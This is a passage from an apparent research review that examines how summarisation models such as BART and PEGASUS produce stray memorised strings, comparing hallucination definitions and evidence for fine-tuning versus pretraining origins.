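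Even experts can find it hard to decide whether the formula is wrong. Wallace and colleagues asked a doctor to rate 100 summaries from each of five versions of BART. Between 88 and 97 of each hundred were fluent, but only 34 to 54 agreed reasonably well with the reviewers' conclusions. (They call this agreement "factuality", though it measures neither truth nor support in the source.) A second doctor rated a small subset and gave noticeably higher scores. The two disagreed most often where the reviewers had found little reliable evidence but cautiously hinted at a benefit, and the summary included only the lack of evidence. Such a summary is partly right but omits the possible benefit, which a patient might most want to know about.

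Ramprasad and Marshall (2023), in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*, judged that their two models wrote fluent, relevant summaries but added too many unsupported statements for clinical use.

### Recall and invention

In everyday use, hallucination and memorisation are opposites, since one is invention and the other accurate recall. Some research treats them this way too. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) describes fabrication and recall as opposite outcomes of the same process. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for 100 academic references without giving it any documents. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 didn't exist. For papers with more than about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the reference almost word for word.

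That makes sense when the task is to recall a real reference. But a summariser's task is to summarise its source, so it fails if it reproduces a different page, even perfectly. A string counts as memorised because of how it relates to the training data, and as a hallucination, in the sense used here, because of how it relates to the source document, so the same string can be both. Hallucination surveys now allow for this. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), for example, lists verbatim memorisation among the causes of hallucination.

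The GustavoM summary resembles what *FictionalQA* (2025) calls stylistic memorisation, in which a model keeps the form of a training text but changes its content.

### How current definitions would class the strings

Recent definitions of hallucination differ mainly in what they compare the output with. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) compares it with the world, defining hallucinations as confident, plausible statements that are factually incorrect. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates conflicts with world knowledge from unfaithfulness to the input. The second category includes "context fabrication", meaning content that goes beyond what the prompt or retrieved text covers. The stray strings fit this description well.

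*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination partly by reference to the training data. It calls output extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it. It also states that content supported by any part of the training data is not a hallucination, which would exempt all memorised text if it applied to both kinds. The exemption seems to cover only the extrinsic kind, because the paper classes a true answer as an intrinsic hallucination in one of its examples. In that example, a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. On this reading, a memorised advertisement in a summary would also count as an intrinsic hallucination.

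Applied to three of the strings, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Transfer-news line | Letters-series opening, copied exactly | "Insufficient evidence" where the source reports a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues (source document) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (world) | No, unless implied claims count | Yes, if it implies that the document belongs to the series | Yes, if the benefit is real |
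| Liu and colleagues (chosen reference, here the source) | No, unless implied claims count | Yes, if anything missing from the source counts as false; otherwise unknown | Yes |
| Bang and colleagues (input and training data) | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |

The same advertisement can thus be an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or none at all, depending on the definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences between benchmark results partly reflect differences in how the benchmarks define hallucination. It counts a response as a hallucination if it doesn't match the evidence that the model was supposed to use. This definition suits summarising well, because the evidence is the source document. Under it, a model could answer every question on a factual benchmark correctly and still hallucinate by ending its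 football summaries with an invitation to click on a link, if the source contains no such invitation.

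## Were the strings really absent from the fine-tuning data?

Salkar and colleagues suggested pretraining as the source because they had not found some strings in the fine-tuning data. They reported this for two strings, the opening of the letters series and the transfer-news line. The fine-tuning dataset contains almost the same words in both cases.

### The letters from African journalists

Salkar and colleagues searched XSum for a fourteen-word string that begins "In our series of letters from African-American journalists" and then introduces the film-maker and columnist Farai Sevenzo. A year earlier, Xu and Durrett (2021) reported in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* that "in our series of letters from African journalists" opens 0.5% of XSum's summaries. That would be about 1,000 of the 204,045 training summaries.

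The two openings differ by one word, which is enough to make an exact search for all fourteen words fail. A search for shorter pieces would have found matches. Of the string's eleven overlapping 4-grams, the first three ("In our series of", "our series of letters" and "series of letters from") are all in XSum. The next four include "African-American", so they can't match the usual wording. The last four cover Sevenzo's job and name, and would match if any training summary introduces him in the same way. Salkar and colleagues checked shorter pieces of "this paper reports the results of an investigation", but they report no such check here. They looked for Sevenzo's name in CNN/DailyMail but don't mention looking in XSum, where a BBC columnist is far more likely to appear.

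The 0.5% figure is probably too high. Xu and Durrett also report how often a particular word follows another, and "letters" follows "of" in 0.1% of cases. XSum's training summaries contain about 4.3 million words, and "of" should make up 2 or 3% of them, or roughly 100,000. "Letters" would then follow "of" in about 100 summaries. If 1,000 summaries opened with the formula, as the 0.5% figure implies, "letters" would follow "of" in nearer 1% of cases. That would also mean two or three letters a week throughout the eight years that XSum covers, which is a lot for one series of columns. The true figure may be 0.05%, although the mismatch could also arise if the table includes words from the articles as well as the summaries.

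Even 100 copies are plenty for a model to learn an opening from. The lower figure also makes BART's behaviour less strange. BART wrote the Sevenzo string in 0.14% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, about three times 0.05%. The excess for "this paper reports" was far larger.

Xu and Durrett also have more direct evidence that BART learned the formula in fine-tuning. They ran BART without any source document, before and after fine-tuning on XSum, and looked for words that only the fine-tuned version predicted with confidence. "From" after "letters" and "journalists" after "African" were often among them. These pairs are much more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/DailyMail's:

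| Word pair | Share of the first word's occurrences in XSum | Same share in CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| letters → from | 49.4% | 2.6% |
| African → journalists | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| All pairs of this kind, together | 16.2% | 6.0% |

If BART had already known the formula well from pretraining, the version without fine-tuning should have predicted "journalists" too.

So fine-tuning alone explains this example. BART reproduced a BBC formula with one word changed, which is near-verbatim memorisation. The change may come from pretraining, since "African-American" is common in American news, or from the CNN articles that BART was summarising. PEGASUS kept "African" but wrote "filmmaker" where BART wrote "film-maker", and that difference alone would also make an exact search fail.

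### The transfer-news line

"Click here for all the latest transfer news" is a harder case. PEGASUS wrote it after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, but Salkar and colleagues found no copy of it in that dataset.

Very similar lines appear in CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) prints two from the test set. A summary about Conor McGregor's tattoo ends "Click here for all the latest UFC news", and one about an injured striker ends "Click here for all the latest Manchester United news". The paper presents the first as an example of noise in the data. PEGASUS's line follows the same template, with "transfer" in place of the sport or club.

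Other reference summaries end with a link in a different form. In the PEGASUS paper, Zhang and colleagues print a test summary of Chelsea's summer fixtures that ends "read: chelsea interested in 43m antoine griezmann". PEGASUS's own summary of that article has no such ending, so the model doesn't add a link to every football story.

A model can't learn from test summaries, however. What matters is whether the training summaries contain these lines too. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, used simple search patterns to estimate how many reference summaries are flawed. They counted links to other articles, placeholder text, stray web code and passages with no information:

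| Part of CNN/DailyMail | Flawed summaries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.47% | 1,350 of 287,113 |
| Validation (used for checks during development) | 5.92% | 790 of 13,368 |
| Test | 4.19% | 480 of 11,490 |

The published CNN/DailyMail example is another football summary, which ends with a "READ:" link to a story about Manchester United's Christmas party. The test set is about nine times as noisy as the training set, probably because the dataset is split by date. The validation and test articles are from March and April 2015, and the training articles are older. If the *Daily Mail* began adding these links to its bullet points shortly before then, only the newest training articles would have them.

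About 1,350 flawed training summaries could easily include enough "click here" endings for PEGASUS to learn the template. It would then only have to fill in "transfer" for a story about a player changing clubs. But Kryściński and colleagues don't separate "click here" lines from the other flaws, and no one has published a count of them in the training set.

The exact line may also be in the training set in a form the search missed. The dataset exists in several versions. In the copy provided by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, one release restored capital letters, another put each summary sentence on its own line, and a later one removed an extra space before full stops. In a copy with capitals, a case-sensitive search for "click here" would miss both "Click here" and "CLICK HERE". If the search split text at spaces, "news" wouldn't match "news.". Salkar and colleagues don't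 specify which version they searched or whether they ignored case.

Cleaning also changed other characters. The Griezmann line has evidently lost a pound sign before "43m", and the article above it has "mourinhos side" without an apostrophe. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) notes that brackets can appear in the articles as the codes "-lrb-" and "-rrb-". It also found that the fourth sentence of many articles is "scroll down for video", so cleaning left some of the web pages' navigation text in the articles too.

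The origin of the transfer-news line is therefore still uncertain. Fine-tuning is the simpler explanation because the template is so similar, but the exact line could also have been in PEGASUS's pretraining data. A case-insensitive search of the training summaries for "click here for all the latest" would largely settle the question.

### How repeated summaries encourage recall

A summariser can also recall something from its fine-tuning data without repeating any long string. To study this, Choubey and colleagues calculated what percentage of the 4-grams in each test article's reference summary also appeared in the training summaries, then divided the test set into bands by that percentage.

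XSum's summaries are very repetitive. In about 23% of the test summaries, more than 45% of the 4-grams also occur in training summaries, and in 819 of the roughly 11,300 test summaries, more than 70% do. Journalists wrote all of these summaries, so a summary can share many short phrases with the training data without anyone having copied it.

The researchers compared BART, PEGASUS and BRIO on these bands. On XSum they also tested REINA, which finds the training article most similar to the new one and adds that article's summary to the model's input. They scored each output by the two-word sequences it shared with the reference summary. On XSum, scores were up to five times higher in the most familiar band than in the least familiar, compared with about one and a half times on CNN/DailyMail. Good average scores on XSum therefore depend partly on the test summaries being similar to the training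 summaries.

They also counted "remembered" entities, which are names, dates and similar details that appear in both the system's summary and the reference summary but not in the source document. On XSum, the share of these entities rose with overlap, and for REINA it more than tripled from the lowest overlap band to the highest. On CNN/DailyMail it stayed at about 0.6%, because those systems mostly copy names from the article. Some of these additions are true, since the journalist included them too. The measure misses wrong details that a model reproduces from its training data, because they won't be in the reference summary.

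The error about the Russia investigation, described earlier, is an example. The three systems that made it each worded it differently. BART wrote that a key witness was likely to testify in person, and PEGASUS wrote that she had changed her lawyer. An exact search for either sentence might find nothing in XSum, even though the investigation appears there.

Choubey and colleagues attribute the shared error to the fine-tuning data that all three systems used. This is plausible but not certain, because the models had probably been trained on many mentions of the investigation before they were fine-tuned on XSum. BART's pretraining news and HugeNews, one of PEGASUS's two pretraining corpora, both date partly from the years of the investigation.

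The experiments with limits on repetition are better evidence because they change the fine-tuning data and keep the pretraining the same. The researchers went through the training pairs in random order and left out any pair whose summary would push some 4-gram above a chosen limit. They did this three times for each limit, trained a BART model on each result, and averaged the scores. The limits removed a great deal of data:

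| Most often that any 4-gram may occur | XSum pairs kept | CNN/DailyMail pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| 5 | 76,000 | 86,000 |
| 10 | 102,000 | 124,000 |
| 25 | 136,000 | 177,000 |
| No limit | 204,000 | 287,000 |

A limit of 25 leaves at most 25 summaries from the letters series, since they all contain "series of letters from".

In the least familiar band, models trained under the strictest limit reached up to 95% of the score of those trained on everything. The extra, repetitive pairs mainly helped with test summaries that resembled them, and they also led to more unsupported names on XSum. In the least familiar band, unsupported names increased but "remembered" entities did not, so the additional names weren't in the journalists' summaries either. Choubey and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling facts from unrelated training summaries, which is close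 to what happens in the letters example. The automatic measure can't distinguish a recalled name from an invented one, but their test with altered names, described earlier, supports recall.

Limiting repetition also shrinks the training set, which could affect the results, so the researchers compared sets of similar size with little and with much repetition. Models trained on the repetitive sets had better scores on average, except in the least familiar band, where training on the varied sets gave better scores.

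Three of the paper's authors also judged summaries of 100 recent CNN articles. They first compared two XSum models for invented facts. The model with a limit of 25 did better on 17 articles and the unlimited one on 13, a gap that chance could easily produce. They then compared two BRIO models. Both had first trained on all of XSum, and the limit applied only to the later stage, in which BRIO learns to rank candidate summaries. The limited model did better on 19 articles and the unlimited one on 7, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

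Another experiment suggests that repetition in pretraining could have a similar effect. The researchers took news pages from C4 and trained BART to write the most representative sentence of each page from the rest, treating that sentence as the summary, much as in PEGASUS's pretraining. As they allowed more repeated 4-grams, a larger share of the names in the models' summaries were missing from the source. So we can't tell from the link between repetition and unsupported names alone which stage of training a particular string came from.

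### Why fine-tuning for summarising may leave more behind

Fine-tuning on some tasks seems to cause much more memorisation than on others. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models the beginnings of 10,000 training documents for each task. They then used a plagiarism detector to check whether the output matched the withheld part of any training document. The detector counted exact copies, paraphrases, and condensed or expanded versions of the same idea as matches.

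For a public BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, the detector flagged 20.7% of the outputs. The rate was 19.6% for a medical dialogue model, at most 0.3% for two question-answering models, and zero for translation and for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. These models differ in much more than their task, so the researchers also fine-tuned the same T5 model for each one:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Exact copies after fine-tuning |
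|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% | 4.23% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% | 0.02% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% | 0.04% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.00% |

In another test, a model trained to summarise a set of clothing reviews memorised more than one trained to classify the same reviews. As model size increased from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, memorisation grew for summarising but stayed low for classification.

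Zeng and colleagues explain the difference by how much of a document each task requires. They represent a document as a table of numbers $Z$ with $d$ rows and $D$ columns, built from a much smaller table $X$ of hidden features with $k$ rows and $K$ columns:

$$Z = UXV$$

In this simplified model, a classifier only has to produce one number, a weighted combination of the features, which it can do by learning $d + D$ numbers. A summariser has to recover all of $X$, which takes $dk + DK$ numbers. If $d$ is 1,000, $D$ is 500, and $k$ and $K$ are both 50, the classifier learns 1,500 numbers and the summariser 75,000. The researchers argue that a model that has to learn more about its input will also memorise more of it. In line with this, their summarisers spread their attention across the whole input, while their classifiers concentrated on a few words.

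The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion. $U$ and $V$ are the same for every document, so learning them doesn't store any particular document. Someone who has the output could use them to reconstruct the input, but that is different from a model reciting an old document when it receives a new one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has extended the theory to large, non-linear models.

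The measured rates may also overstate memorisation in summarising. *Facet-Aware Evaluation* found that sentences similar to the first three often recur later in CNN/DailyMail articles, so a model that copies the opening could match the withheld part without having memorised anything. Such matches are even more likely in the news collection used for T5, which groups several articles on the same event. This may be why the detector flagged 14% of T5's outputs before any fine-tuning. The rise of about eight percentage points from that level is the better estimate of what fine-tuning added.

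The study measures recall of source documents, but the letters formula comes from reference summaries. Models learn to write the reference summaries, so I expect them to memorise those more readily, though the study doesn't test this.

In its results, exact copies account for only 1.3 of the 20.7 percentage points for BART and about a fifth of T5's total after fine-tuning. Even if some of the looser matches are spurious, a search for identical strings would miss most of what the detector found.

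### What "absent" should mean

A model $f$ has memorised a string $s$ verbatim, under the standard definition, if the training data contain some passage $p$ followed by $s$, and $f(p) = s$ exactly. Zeng and colleagues recount that Ippolito and colleagues built an efficient defence that stopped a model from producing exact training sentences, described in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Training data still leaked, so Ippolito and colleagues also used a looser definition, based on a score for how much wording two texts share.

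The same problem arises in tracing stock sentences, and the answer depends on the kind of search:

| Search | Letters opening in XSum | Transfer-news line in CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Identical string | No match | No match |
| Ignoring case, punctuation and spacing | No match possible with "African journalists" | No published result |
| Allowing one changed word or name | Matches the formula reported by Xu and Durrett | Matches test summaries; no published count for training summaries |

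Before claiming that a string is absent from the fine-tuning data, researchers should search both the training summaries and the source documents, ignoring formatting and allowing for a few changed words. They should also report the longest part of the string that does occur and how often it occurs.

Soft matching can also produce false matches, because a loose enough search will find something similar to almost any sentence. Nearly a quarter of the XSum test summaries share over 45% of their 4-grams with the training summaries, so a similar overlap in a machine summary is weak evidence of memorisation. A long, distinctive run such as "in our series of letters from" is much stronger evidence than the same amount of overlap scattered across everyday phrases.

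Even if a soft search of the fine-tuning data finds nothing, the model may have composed the string itself. To attribute the string to pretraining, researchers also need to find it in the pretraining corpus or show that the model could produce it before fine-tuning.

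## What evidence ties the text to pretraining corpora?

Apparently nobody has published a search of a pretraining corpus for the strings that Salkar and colleagues found, so the evidence for a pretraining origin is indirect. A match in the corpus would show only that a model could have learned the sentence there, so testing the model before fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. The best evidence would come from changing the training data and checking whether the sentence disappears from the output.

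### Summaries that were already on the web

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, the web corpus used to pretrain T5 and one version of PEGASUS, for the reference summaries in XSum's test set. They found exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, for 15.49% of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues had estimated the overlap at 15 to 20% with a looser measure, the share of a summary's two-word sequences that occur on a single page. Short texts match more often; for example, in a set of Reddit posts, Dodge and colleagues found 24.88% of the short summaries in C4 but only 1.87% of the long ones.

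The letters series is probably in C4 too. The available figures suggest that between 100 and 1,000 of XSum's training summaries open with the formula. If C4 contains about 15% of them, it has roughly 15 to 150 copies of the formula from those articles alone. Pretraining on C4 could therefore have exposed a PEGASUS model to the formula before it was fine-tuned on XSum.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their models benefited from the overlap. They removed the overlapping summaries from the test set and recalculated the ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording a machine summary shares with the reference. The scores changed by no more than 1%. If the overlapping articles were otherwise of average difficulty, PEGASUS could have reproduced at most about 3% of their summaries verbatim, because perfect scores on more of them would have changed the average by more than 1%. The researchers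 also read the cases where every two-word sequence of the reference summary occurred on a C4 page. They found that the models' summaries were very different from the journalists' and concluded that there was "no clear memorization".

This result counts against the idea that PEGASUS stored individual pages, because the conditions favoured memorisation. The large model trained for 500,000 steps with 8,192 documents per step, or about 4.1 billion documents in total, enough to cover C4's 350 million pages nearly twelve times. A BBC introduction often shares many words with the rest of its page, so the model was probably trained to generate some of these exact sentences during pretraining, yet it still produced different text after fine-tuning.

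Boilerplate is different because it appears on many pages. A line on 1,000 pages would have come up almost 12,000 times. Zhang and colleagues checked only the correct summary of each test article, so a model could pass their check and still add a stock line to the wrong article.

### Searching for a whole sentence

C4 is available for download, and Dodge and colleagues planned to keep a searchable index of it online until the end of 2021, so anyone could search it for the transfer-news line that PEGASUS generated. But the cleaning of both PEGASUS corpora makes a match less likely. C4 kept only lines that end in a full stop or similar mark, which link lines usually lack. For HugeNews, the other corpus, Zhang and colleagues extracted only the main text of each article, which should have left out most links. Some copies may have survived inside articles, but fine-tuning remains the more likely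 source.

Comparing the two versions of PEGASUS could also help test where the text comes from, because they share a network and a pretraining task but differ in their corpus. If someone fine-tuned both on the same data and only the HugeNews version wrote the transfer-news line, that would be evidence that the line came from HugeNews. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions' scores on twelve datasets, but they did not count stray sentences like this one.

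For newer models, researchers can search all of the training data if the developer has published it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. For the largest of these, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from the later stages of training. The system traces a typical answer in about four and a half seconds.

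The system relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. From each position in the model's output, it finds the longest run of words that occurs somewhere in the training data, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the runs with the lowest value of

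$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training data. Both length and rare words make the product smaller. The system keeps one run for every 20 tokens of output, rounded up, so a summary of 50 tokens gets three. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each run.

If the corpus contained the usual opening of the letters series, the program would have found "In our series of letters from African" and then started a new run after the word that differs.

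OLMoTrace is weaker at tracing stray text, however, because it ranks the retrieved documents by how well they match the user's prompt and the whole answer. A page that supplied an unrelated sentence has little in common with the rest of the summary, so it would rank near the bottom. Searching for the stray sentence alone is a better way to find its origin.

Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the system found the same words in hobbit fan fiction. The model may have learned the phrase from that page, from another page, or from none in particular. Influence functions are closer to a causal test because they use the model's gradients to estimate how much each training example affected an output, but they need too much computation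 to run on trillions of tokens.

Changed names also cause problems for exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the text into short runs that many documents shared. A stock newspaper introduction with a different columnist's name would break up in the same way.

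*Infini-gram mini* (2025) extends exact search to even larger web crawls and uses it to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. Searching more text makes it more likely to find a match, including a match with a page the model never saw, so larger indexes do not remove this difficulty.

### Patterns of grammar

The grammatical patterns that Shaib and colleagues found in OLMo's pretraining data are good evidence that machine summaries inherit something from pretraining, but not that they inherit wording. The paper's abstract gives figures of 76% and 35%, which differ slightly from those in the results section. It also describes the 35% as the share for human-written text, while the results section describes the corresponding figure as the share for random sequences.

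The researchers chose the patterns because they were frequent in the models' output. Patterns that are common in one large body of English tend to be common in others, so these would probably be more common in the pretraining data than random sequences even if the models had no distinctive tendencies. A fairer comparison would use patterns that people often repeat in their own summaries.

Their evidence on timing is better. OLMo's developers saved copies of the model during pretraining, and Shaib and colleagues measured each copy's perplexity on the patterned text. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text a high probability. By the first saved copy, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity had fallen to about 200 for text that fitted the patterns, compared with about 500 for other six-word sequences. Fine-tuning came much later, so the model can't have first learned these patterns then.

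A model can write a new sentence using a pattern from its pretraining data. Shaib and colleagues examined OLMo's summary of reviews of the film *The Last Black Man in San Francisco*. They found 33 of the summary's 35 repeated patterns in the pretraining data, but not the summary itself.

A separate test of memorised wording used passages that are among the most often repeated in a sample of the pretraining data. Given the beginning of such a passage, OLMo continued it word for word in 5.3% of cases and with at least the same grammar in 6.4%. The additional cases were often near-verbatim copies. In one, a rent of $5.94 per square foot became $13.92, and in another, an "account owner" became an "account proprietor". An exact search would therefore miss about one in six of the continuations that matched in grammar. The low totals also show that a passage can be very common in a corpus without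 the model being able to recite it.

### What BART predicts without a document

A corpus search looks at the training data, while an ablation tests the model itself. Xu and Durrett based their finding about the letters formula on a comparison of three versions of BART at every step of a summary:

1. The full summariser sees the source document and the words written so far.
2. The fine-tuned summariser sees only the words written so far.
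3. Pretrained BART, before any fine-tuning, also sees only the words written so far.

Each version gives a probability to every possible next token. To compare two versions, Xu and Durrett add up the differences between their probabilities:

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This L1 distance is 0 if the two versions make identical predictions, and 2 if they have no token in common. Suppose a summary so far reads "Danny Welbeck was named man of the". The full summariser and pretrained BART both give "match" a probability of 0.99, so the distance between them is close to 0. The fine-tuned version without the document gives 0.99 to "year" instead. Its distance from the full summariser is at least 1.96, because the two differ by at least 0.98 on each of these words.

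The researchers plotted each prediction by its two distances from the full summariser and divided the map into regions. These are the results for BART's summaries of XSum articles:

| Type of prediction | Distance of pretrained BART from the full summariser | Distance of fine-tuned BART without the document | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the document | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% |
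| Language-model-like | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Points to pretraining | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Points to fine-tuning | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% |

Another 8% or so fall between the regions. Most of a summary therefore depends on the document. The language-model-like group is mostly prepositions, articles and obvious continuations, such as "Nations" after "United". The group that points to pretraining contains about one token for every two summaries, and 37% of those tokens are part of proper names.

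CNN/DailyMail has more of these pretraining cases than XSum, and Xu and Durrett took their examples from it. The most suspicious example begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". After "Kylie", pretrained BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99, although Kylie Minogue is also famous. Without the document, the fine-tuned version gave 0.99 to "Min", the start of "Minogue". This article may well have been in BART's pretraining data. Other examples are less convincing, because a model could predict "Miliband" after "Ed" in a sentence about the Labour Party, or "Department" after "U.S. State", without having memorised the article.

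Xu and Durrett then searched for CNN/DailyMail examples in OpenWebText, the part of BART's pretraining corpus made up of web pages linked from Reddit. They took pages from the CNN and Daily Mail sites from March to May 2015, and counted a match when a page shared more than three seven-word sequences with a reference summary. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation examples (3.31%). More than 90% of the matches they inspected contained large parts of the reference summary. They think BART probably memorised some articles together with their summaries. This is plausible, but they report the overlap for the dataset as a whole and do not show that the Jenner article was one of the matches.

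These examples also differ from the stray strings because the predicted word is always in the source document, often in the same phrase. The document that BART had to summarise begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie Jenner's famous pout". The examples therefore suggest that BART had already been trained on some of the documents, but they don't show it adding memorised text that a document lacks.

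Stray text from pretraining should rarely appear in the pretraining region. Suppose PEGASUS learned the transfer-news line in pretraining and has written everything except the last word. The pretrained model should predict "news" without seeing an article. The fine-tuned model should predict it too, because the article has no bearing on the word. Both distances would then be close to 0, so the prediction would count as language-model-like, as "Nations" does after "United". The pretraining region is for words that the fine-tuned model predicts only when it has the article, and the article supports most of those words.

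The method can still help if researchers apply it to distinctive words. A model could write "news" after "all the latest transfer" without having memorized the phrase, but few models would write "Sevenzo" after "columnist Farai" unless he appeared in their training data. If pretrained BART gave that name a high probability, pretraining would be a possible source. If only the fine-tuned version did, XSum would be the obvious one. The test requires no new training. Xu and Durrett's appendix already contains a clue, a summary of an XSum article by BART fine-tuned on that dataset. The summary opens with the letters formula and introduces "film maker and columnist Farai Sevenzo", who looks at the problems of Nigeria's president. Salkar and colleagues found nearly the same sentence in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, but here it seems to suit the article.

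The method has two other limits. It conditions on the words already written, so it can show that a model can finish a stock sentence but not why the model started one. The fine-tuned version may also behave oddly without a document, because it always had one in training. To check this, Xu and Durrett fine-tuned another BART model to write summaries from an empty input. Its top prediction matched that of the summariser run without a document in 55% of cases. They consider this high enough to justify the method, but it leaves a good deal of uncertainty about any single prediction.

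### Changing the fine-tuning data

A recent study of books comes closest to testing the origin of the stray text in summaries. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the books of a single novelist, Haruki Murakami. The models then produced long passages from other authors' books, the longest more than 460 words. Those books were not in the fine-tuning data, and a model is extremely unlikely to compose hundreds of matching words by chance, so the passages must have come from an earlier stage of training.

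The researchers then varied the fine-tuning data and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long verbatim passages. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with pretraining. Woolf's novels are widely available online, so the models had almost certainly been trained on them already, whereas the machine-written stories were new. On this account, fine-tuning on text from pretraining makes a model more likely to reproduce other text it memorized.

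If summarisers behave the same way, fine-tuning could cause them to output strings that are absent from the fine-tuning data. XSum and CNN/DailyMail consist of published web articles, some of which are also in the pretraining corpora, so they resemble Woolf's novels more than the machine-written stories. Fine-tuning on them could cause a summariser to reproduce news boilerplate from pretraining that neither dataset contains.

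This comparison is limited evidence. The three models are far larger than BART or PEGASUS, and larger models generally memorise more. They were also writing literary prose, not summaries. Woolf's novels differ from machine-written stories in style and difficulty, as well as in whether the models were trained on them. Unpublished stories by human writers would make a better control.

The study also gives a striking example of how exact matching can mislead. Liu and colleagues took up to 50 of the longest passages recovered from each book and looked for them in two web corpora with a total of more than 8 trillion tokens:

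| Passages | Absent under exact matching | Absent when case and punctuation are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths | About 61% | Much lower |
| More than 150 words | About 90% | About 13% |

So roughly three-quarters of the longest passages failed to match exactly only because of differences in capitals or punctuation. The soft matching did not allow for changed words. Such differences should matter less for an eight-word line, which has fewer places for a comma or quotation mark to differ. The remaining 13% may come from sources that the two corpora lack. Failing to find a passage in one corpus therefore doesn't rule out pretraining as its source, since the developers may have used other data.

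### Associations instead of stored pages

Pretraining can also lead a model to put unsupported content into a summary even if it hasn't stored any particular page. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied summaries that give a person the wrong nationality. In the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, they replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left everything else unchanged, including the stated nationality. When they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara, BART's summary said that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography mentions neither Tokyo nor his parents.

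They also gave the pretrained models a name with no biography and asked them to fill in the person's country. BART and PEGASUS had not yet been fine-tuned at this point, so any success must reflect what they had learned in pretraining. The table compares these guesses with the errors that the two systems made after fine-tuning on XSum:

| Origin of the inserted name | BART: summaries with the wrong nationality | BART: correct guesses before fine-tuning | PEGASUS: summaries with the wrong nationality | PEGASUS: correct guesses before fine-tuning |
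|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 15.7% |

Both systems made the most errors with Asian names, which were also the names whose nationality they guessed best. Across the 15 countries in the study, the rank correlation between guessing accuracy and errors was about 0.8 for each system (1 would mean identical rankings). PEGASUS made far fewer errors than BART, probably because it copied more. Its copied fragments averaged about eight and a half tokens, compared with two for BART.

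Ladhak and colleagues considered whether the models had simply memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names the researchers inserted. They argue that memorisation should have produced high error rates for every nationality, since all the names came from Wikipedia, but a model may have memorised some countries' pages better than others. More persuasively, they also inserted names from a source other than Wikipedia and found a similar pattern, with error rates of 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese. The models seem to have learned what names from a country look like and applied that to people absent from their training data.

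BART made fewer of these errors after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or on *New York Times* articles, but the correlation with its earlier guesses was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. On XSum, fine-tuning only a small set of added weights cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, and fine-tuning only the last layer cut it to 4.6%. In each case, the errors remained concentrated on much the same nationalities. Pretraining therefore seems to determine which names lead to errors, while fine-tuning affects how often those errors appear in summaries.

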